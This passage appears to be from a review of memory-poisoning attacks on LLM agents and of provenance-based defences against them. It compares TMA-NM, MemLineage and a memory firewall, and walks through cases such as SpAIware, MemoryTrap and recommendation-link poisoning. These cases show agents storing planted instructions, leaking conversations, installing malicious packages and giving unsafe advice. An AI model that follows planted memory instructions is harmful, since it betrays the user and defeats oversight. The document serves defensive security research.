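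### A payment justified by a web page

Suppose an attacker changes the payment account on a supplier's web page to account 222. An office assistant reads the page and saves the note "This supplier takes payments on account 222". Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to pay the supplier's £400 invoice. A genuine change of account would have left the same note, so a text filter can't distinguish the two cases.

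TMA-NM, the system Louck built, would handle the payment like this:

1. When the assistant saves the note, the monitor marks it as untrusted because it derives from a web page.
2. The assistant proposes to pay £400 to account 222. The gate finds that the untrusted note is the reason for the account number.
3. The gate counts the independent trusted principals that support 222. The company's supplier register and the bank both list account 111, so the count is 0, and the gate needs 2.
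4. The gate looks for the user's approval of this exact payment. An approval names the tool, the account and the amount, and works only once. There isn't one, so the gate refuses.

If the supplier really has changed banks and both records list 222, the payment goes through. If only one record lists 222, the user has to approve the payment.

The first step requires the monitor to know that the note came from the page, which is a form of derivation tracking. Louck's monitor does this cautiously, for example by giving a tool's output the lowest trust level of anything that went into the tool. The practical contrast is therefore between links that trusted software records and links that a model guesses or an attacker can erase. Louck accepts that a derivation tracker with unforgeable origin tokens would be an instance of TMA-NM rather than an alternative to it.

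### How the theorem compared with experiments

Louck tested five approaches on eight models from six companies, with actions such as payments, purchases and sending data. The laundering column averages the three routes.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Supported legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
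| Derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Information-flow control that assumes clean memory | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The middle rows are weaker evidence than they appear. Louck wrote each rival system as a fixed rule, so the results measure how often the models attempted the action, not how well the published systems work. For example, the rule for derivation links allows an action whenever laundering has erased the link. Without a defence, summarised attacks succeeded 74% of the time and echoed ones 68%. The rule allows both kinds and blocks manufactured corroboration, which gives (74 + 68 + 0) / 3 ≈ 47%, the figure in the table.

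A test with real language-model judges says more about filters. Three models scored memories from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the gate blocked an action:

| Blocking threshold | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 18.5% | 85.2% |
| 75 | 25.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 100% |

No setting both stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action, as the theorem predicts. But moving the threshold from 100 to 75 more than halved the successful attacks without blocking any of the 27 legitimate actions. The laundered texts evidently still contained clues, so Louck's explanation that both kinds of entry read as benign is too strong.

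TMA-NM also blocked all 1,152 attempts in reproductions of four published attacks, which succeeded 38.2% of the time against an undefended agent. In a test on Mem0, the attack success rate fell from 50% to 0% (0 out of 96). The monitor kept its labels in a separate record, so Mem0 couldn't change them when it rewrote entries.

### MemLineage

The derivation tracker that Louck used as a model for the "derivation links" rule is a system from May 2026. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, give each entry a cryptographic signature, a trust level and weighted links to its parents, the entries that were in the prompt when the agent wrote it. Trust runs from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number is worse. A new entry c takes the worst level among its strongly linked parents:

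trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > θ }

Here w(p, c) is the weight of the link from parent p, and θ is a threshold. In the payment example, the web page has level 3. If its link to the note has weight 0.9 and θ is 0.3, the note also gets level 3. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists along any chain in which every link's weight is above θ.

The proof therefore depends on the weights. The simplest method gives every entry in the prompt a weight of 1, which catches all of them but also taints notes that made no use of the untrusted text. Another asks a language model how much each parent influenced the new entry. Suppose its confidence falls by 30% with each rewriting. After five rewritings, the last link has a weight of

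0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

That is below 0.3, so no parent counts. MemLineage then labels the entry "trusted" by default, and the payment to account 222 can go ahead. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this and offer a strict mode that refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no known parent. This mode closes the gap for entries with missing links, but it also blocked a legitimate instruction that a user had saved directly. For long chains of summaries, they recommend a lower threshold.

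MemLineage's gate checks each sensitive value separately. A trusted bill can authorise the account number for a payment, but a web page cannot. If the bill lists account 111 and the proposed payment uses 222, the gate can replace 222 with 111 and retry. In 13 test cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, this method blocked every value from the attacker and completed nine of the intended actions. A rule that refused whenever untrusted text was present completed none.

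The main security results come from scripted cases. MemLineage stopped all three modelled attacks, and signatures alone stopped only the one whose author had no registered key. In a small live test, GPT-5.3-codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. The 95% interval for the rate with MemLineage goes up to 16%.

Ouyang and Hou also tested six pairs, each combining a banking task with an attack, on an agent deliberately made willing to trust tool output. The gate reduced successful attacks from six to zero. With refusal alone, the agent finished two of the six tasks, and replacing the attacker's values raised this to four. But the trusted bills came from the benchmark's answers, so a company would need a reliable source of invoices before the gate could correct a payment.

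### A firewall that matches authority to risk

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often summarising erases the source of remembered content. They had six language models write memories from scenarios based on AgentDojo. In 95.8% to 100% of the malicious cases, the memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. One small model's memories led to an unauthorised action in only 8.3% of cases, although 99% of them had lost their source, so a low rate of immediate harm doesn't show that the stored memories are safe.

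Their defence, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, orders sources as follows:

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

Each claim gets the authority level of its least trusted source. Reading requires at least external authority, and navigation requires user history. Purchases, messages, deletions and password changes require the user's confirmation. The note about account 222 has only external authority, so the firewall refuses the payment. Under this policy, unlike TMA-NM, the firewall wouldn't accept two trusted registers in place of the user's confirmation.

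The firewall also has to find which memories support a proposed action. It matches account numbers, file names and web addresses against stored records. If several memories match, it applies the trust level of the least trusted one, so an unrelated confirmed note can't authorise a payment.

Xu and colleagues compared it with a content filter and a prompt-injection filter on memories that Qwen2.5-14B had written. The adaptive attacks used indirect wording and split the context.

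| Defence | Ordinary attacks that succeeded | Harmless actions completed | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 100% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Content filter | 20.0% | 50% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 93.3% | 100% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Firewall | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Each set had 30 attacks and 12 harmless cases. The paper cites Llama Guard and Prompt Guard for these two baselines, but both baselines are lists of patterns, such as payment terms and "ignore previous instructions". The results show how easily rewording defeats patterns, but they don't measure how the trained classifiers would have done. Xu and colleagues also did not test existing information-flow systems such as CaMeL and FIDES.

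The firewall's perfect scores follow from the design of the cases. Every harmless action had a recorded confirmation and no attack did, so a gate that checks for a confirmation will separate them. The same is true of a larger test with 3,680 web pages, in which the firewall again stopped every attack and the prompt-injection filter missed 60.9% of them.

Tests with faulty records are more informative:

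| Fault | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of source records missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78.4% |
| 10% of confirmation labels forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risk labels changed to read-only | 11.2% | 100% |

Missing records reduce usefulness, and false records reduce security roughly in proportion to how many there are. Xu and colleagues exclude forged platform records from their guarantee.

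The researchers also tried to recover the source after the summary had erased it. On one set of memories, a filter that looked for signs of the source left attack success unchanged at 86.7%. They also asked a model to infer the source from the text, but a strict version blocked every harmless action and a permissive one let through 98.4% of attacks. These results support recording the source outside the text before the agent summarises it. According to *Compaction Laundering* (2026), the security organisation OWASP already advises attaching provenance to every memory write.

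### False answers and dishonest users

A gate on payments does not prevent false answers. Louck reports that poisoned memories still biased answers at a high rate under every defence, including TMA-NM, and excludes this from the guarantee. To mitigate it, Louck proposes showing the source along with the answer. Ouyang and Hou likewise consider it correct for an agent to use an external document to answer a harmless question, and the firewall permits reading on external authority.

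A clinician who asks for patient A's weight and gets patient B's therefore triggers no gate, even though the next dose may depend on that weight. A developer could treat the patient number in a database lookup as a sensitive value, but none of the three papers tested that.

Such a gate would still have to identify the attacker as untrusted. In MINJA, the false claim arrives through an ordinary user's account. Ouyang and Hou classify user prompts as trusted, so an entry derived only from user prompts gets level 0. They argue that another attack in their tests is an upper bound for query-only attacks like MINJA, but the poison in that test had an untrusted label, which a lying user's entry would not have.

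Louck's threat model partly addresses this by counting another user's message as untrusted. In a shared memory, the monitor could treat an entry as trusted for its author and untrusted for everyone else. That would stop one employee's note from redirecting a colleague's payment, but an honest colleague's note would need the same corroboration. Xu and colleagues list memory shared between customers among the cases their evaluation doesn't fully cover.

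### Useful information from untrusted sources

These gates handle true information from untrusted sources better than a strong ranking penalty does, because the agent can still retrieve the information and use it in answers, though that information can't trigger a consequential action by itself. When Louck removed the option of corroboration, attacks still failed, but task success dropped from 96% to 77%. It is unknown how often two independent records exist for a routine action, and Louck leaves that measurement to future work.

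When corroboration is missing, the user must decide. Xu and colleagues found that one confirmation was enough to complete each of 50 unsupported actions, but they did not measure how carefully people confirm after weeks of such requests. *PerMIT* (2026), a later design with machine-checked proofs, shows the user the exact untrusted text before a tool can use it, and acknowledges that security then depends entirely on the user's decision to accept.

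An agent can also exceed its authority when the words it acts on really are the user's, because compaction may drop one of the user's messages. Suppose the user writes "Pay the invoice" and then "Wait until I've checked the account number". If only the first message survives, its origin label is still correct. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) argues that binding origin alone doesn't catch such omissions, and proposes a gate that requires the user's complete messages in their original order.

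## Reports from deployed assistants

Most experiments on memory poisoning used research agents or memories that the researchers had built themselves. Security researchers have also attacked the memories of commercial assistants, and vendors have reported attempts against their own products. Such a report can prove that a path into memory existed in one version of one product. It rarely gives a success rate, because the researcher usually revises an attack until it works and publishes that version. Outsiders also can't calculate a detection rate, because they don't know how many attacks the vendor's filters stopped.

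Four cases from 2024 to 2026 had different payloads:

| Case | Target | What the attacker wanted in memory |
|---|---|---|
| SpAIware | ChatGPT | An instruction to leak conversations |
| MemoryTrap | Claude Code | An instruction, then false project rules |
| AI recommendation poisoning | Several assistants | Praise for a company |
| Fake travel provider | A simulated assistant | A false fact about whom to contact |

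None of them planted a false reasoning step for the agent to imitate, as MINJA does.

### An instruction in ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT has a memory tool that saves notes about the user for later conversations. Security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* that a web page or document could get ChatGPT to use this tool. When the user asked ChatGPT to read a page containing the attacker's instructions, ChatGPT stored an order to send all future messages and replies to the attacker. The app sent this data in the address of an invisible image that it loaded from the attacker's server.

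Since December 2023, the web version of ChatGPT had used a separate service to check whether a link or image was safe to display. The service did not check what ChatGPT stored, and the macOS app lacked even the display check. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024.

The fix blocked the attacker's way of getting data out. Rehberger wrote that a website could still store anything in ChatGPT's memory, so the fix did nothing against a false memory that only misleads the user. He had reported false memories on their own in May 2024, and OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In July, the text on his test page stopped working, and he found other text that worked.

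Researchers have since found other ways to make an attack on ChatGPT persist. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques, including persistence. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file got ChatGPT to store instructions, and ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each question. Radware calls the instructions highly legitimate-looking, but they still tell the assistant to do something, which gives an injection detector more to find than a bridging step would.

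### False rules in Claude Code's memory

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes on each project in memory files. In the version Cisco tested, it loaded the first 200 lines of these files directly into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types.

The attack, MemoryTrap, starts with a software project from an untrusted source. The user asks Claude Code to set it up, Claude Code offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves. A script runs during the installation and overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer.

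Cisco mentions two approvals by the user but no filter on the contents of memory. The approvals gave little protection because they concerned the project and the installation, and didn't show the user what would end up in memory. A filter on the conversation would probably have missed the new entries, because the script wrote them to disk without going through the agent.

Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every response with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code followed it on every prompt. The researchers then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to store a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it in the project's source code, advised against the usual safer places and gave no warning. According to Cisco, an attacker can word such entries as mandatory project requirements.

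The poison in this case looks more like ordinary work than in the other cases against real products, because a developer might have written an entry about where a project keeps its keys. But the entry is easier to catch than a false patient number, because a language model can recognise bad security advice by itself.

In version 2.1.50, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt. This change gives memory entries less authority over the agent but doesn't check whether they are true. Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including scripts that run under it, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. This boundary is defensible because a malicious script with those permissions could also change the code directly. But a source label based on the account would mark an entry written by such a script as the user's own.

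In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, explains how one poisoned memory object can spread across sessions, users and subagents. Cisco's published demonstration covers one user's computer and mentions teammates only as possible later victims.

### Companies that plant praise for themselves

The best evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory comes from marketing. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were adding "Summarize with AI" buttons to their websites. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

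Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this type in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Every prompt contained a phrase such as "remember" or "in future conversations", and the most aggressive were written to store whole paragraphs of advertising. Free tools generate the buttons, so a company needs almost no technical skill to use them.

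The count is sometimes misreported. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as over 50, which is apparently the number of prompts.

These prompts contain a command, but the memory they create may not. "This site is an authoritative source on finance" looks like a preference a user might have. As with the sleeper attack, the delivery is easier to catch than the stored entry. The prompt also arrives as the user's own message, so a system that ranks memories by source would probably give the claim the same level of trust as anything else the user says.

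Microsoft's Copilot had several protections, including filtering known injection patterns and separating the user's instructions from outside content. Microsoft says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It doesn't say how many people clicked the links, or how many of the 50 prompts added an entry to any assistant's memory.

#### Copilot's checks on memory

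In June, Microsoft (2026) described how Microsoft 365 Copilot protects its memory. Injection classifiers inspect content and remove malicious parts before Copilot stores it. A second check, Task Adherence, compares an explicit memory write with what the user wanted. Copilot also records memory updates in a log that an organisation's security staff can search.

Task Adherence is a sensible defence against a poisoned document, because saving a new preference doesn't match a user's request for only a summary. It seems less suited to the promotional links, where the request to remember something is part of the user's own prompt. Microsoft applies it to "explicit" writes, so it may not cover memories that an assistant extracts in the background.

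Microsoft credits three outside researchers, including Rehberger, whose reports informed this work. The attack it describes in detail is hypothetical, and the company gives no detection or false positive rates for either check. Its design principles go beyond the checks and call for recording each memory's origin and reassessing memories at retrieval.

### How often attackers do this

In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says that attackers don't yet use memory poisoning widely and that the demonstrations come mainly from researchers. This fits the published cases if "attackers" means criminals, but Microsoft's figures show that businesses were already trying it for promotion nine months earlier.

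Criminals do plant text for agents in places other than memory. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) covers a file that the company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. Coding agents read this type of file for instructions about a project, much as they read memory. This one was written to get OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attempt, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

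The file was long and looked like a dull set of engineering guidelines. Forever found that Codex ran the package in more than 90% of attempts, though most tests replaced the attacker's package with a harmless stand-in. Codex refused a short request to install a package. A different attack that the researchers wrote for Claude Code worked about half the time. The real attack is therefore evidence that ordinary-looking text helps a malicious instruction get through, but the text still had to contain the instruction, and the file was not a memory entry.

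According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the flagged servers that connect agents to tools and in 26% of the flagged "skills", which are reusable instructions for agents. These percentages cover only components that Ox had already flagged as suspicious, so they don't show how common such attacks are overall. They also don't show whether any of the instructions ended up in an agent's memory.

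#### Why a MINJA-type case might not turn up

No documented case matches MINJA. The products in these reports mostly remember one user's facts, preferences or projects. MINJA needs a shared memory of worked examples, which is more likely to exist inside a company's own agent, where outside researchers can't test it.

Snyk, a security company, describes research in which documents caused Google Gemini to retain false "facts" in its memory. This is the closest case in a real product to the false-fact poison that passed Aegis's filters. Snyk also says the false facts affected answers to unrelated users. That would require a memory shared between users, so the claim needs stronger evidence than Snyk's summary in a training course.

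The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried the attack. Microsoft advises security teams to search for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite". That search would miss someone who types a false statement about patient records into a hospital's agent, because the attack involves no such link and needs none of those words. A clinician who gets a wrong but believable number may not report it.

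### OWASP's guidance

OWASP's (2025) list of the ten main risks for AI agents, compiled with input from over 100 experts, includes memory and context poisoning as entry ASI06. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a co-lead of that entry presents MemoryTrap as a clear example of such poisoning. The co-lead also worked on the Cisco research, so this isn't an independent assessment.

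The entry has nine guidelines, which the developer Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, applies to a health-tracking app. Among other things, they tell developers to:

- scan every new memory write with both rules and an AI model
- keep different users' memories separate
- record where each entry came from, and look for suspicious updates
- prevent the agent from automatically putting its own output back into trusted memory

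PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* adds that unverified entries should lose weight over time and that a person should review high-risk retrievals.

The rule about the agent's own output addresses MINJA most directly, because the agent itself writes the poisoned entry. Applied strictly, the rule would keep out the bridging step, but it would also keep out nearly everything the agent learns from experience unless someone checks each run before it is trusted.

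Scanning is easier to add, but its usefulness depends on what the scan looks for. Velida's app stores messages without scanning them, and the check Velida suggests only matches patterns for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and terms like "credit card". OWASP's own reference software, Agent Memory Guard, also relies partly on such clues. OWASP lists detectors for injection markers, secrets and personal data, and a check for tampering with entries that should never change. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the software screens every read as well as every write, so it could examine an entry a script had written directly to disk. The tampering check wouldn't help with ordinary memory entries, because an agent must be able to add and revise them.

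There appears to be no published test of the nine guidelines as a set. Agent Memory Guard has a benchmark from its own developer, but the test cases are mostly overt attacks such as instruction overrides, hidden encodings and leaked secrets, so a good score wouldn't show how the software handles a false statement written in ordinary words.

### Forcepoint's travel assistant and risk scores

In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a demonstration of a poisoned travel assistant. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan describes a web page about travel disruption that contains text human visitors can't see. The hidden text is an instruction to the assistant to remember a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake company.

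The demonstration is a short Python program with no language model. It involves no commercial product, so there was no vendor to change anything. The program stores a memory when it finds phrases such as "for future travel tasks", which the sample page contains. It was therefore bound to store the false fact, and its success doesn't show how a real assistant would react.

Faizan says that the example is a concept, not a full attack scenario. Forcepoint is less careful in its marketing, which introduces a report that includes this work by saying that every finding comes from "a working proof of concept, not a hypothetical". IT Pro wrote that a travel assistant "was poisoned", while TechRadar more accurately called the work a threat model in *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*.

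Faizan also proposes a write gate that gives each candidate entry a risk score. The source's reputation counts, though Faizan assigns it no number of points. The other signals are:

| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| A request to remember something or to act on it from now on | 30 |
| A contact, company or web domain that the organisation hasn't seen before | 30 |
| A conflict with an existing memory | 40 |
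| A sensitive subject, such as payments or emergency contacts | 20 |

If the assistant already remembers a different official provider, the fake one gets at least 30 + 40 + 20 = 90 points. A notice of a real provider change would get the same 90, so Faizan has the system hold conflicting memories until the user confirms them.

The program uses a simpler score, and only when the assistant retrieves a memory. It adds 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed the entry, and 25 for each of four kinds of wording: claims of authority, words for providers or support, web domains, and urgency. It blocks any entry that scores 50 or more. An unconfirmed note saying "The IT helpdesk opens at nine" scores 50, so the program blocks it even though it's harmless.

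Faizan reports no test of either score on a set of real or poisoned memories. When the program's rules are applied by hand, the bridging step "patient A's data is saved under patient B" contains none of the listed wordings, so it passes with 25 points if it is unconfirmed. It also passes, with zero points, if the attacker is a user who confirms the entry.
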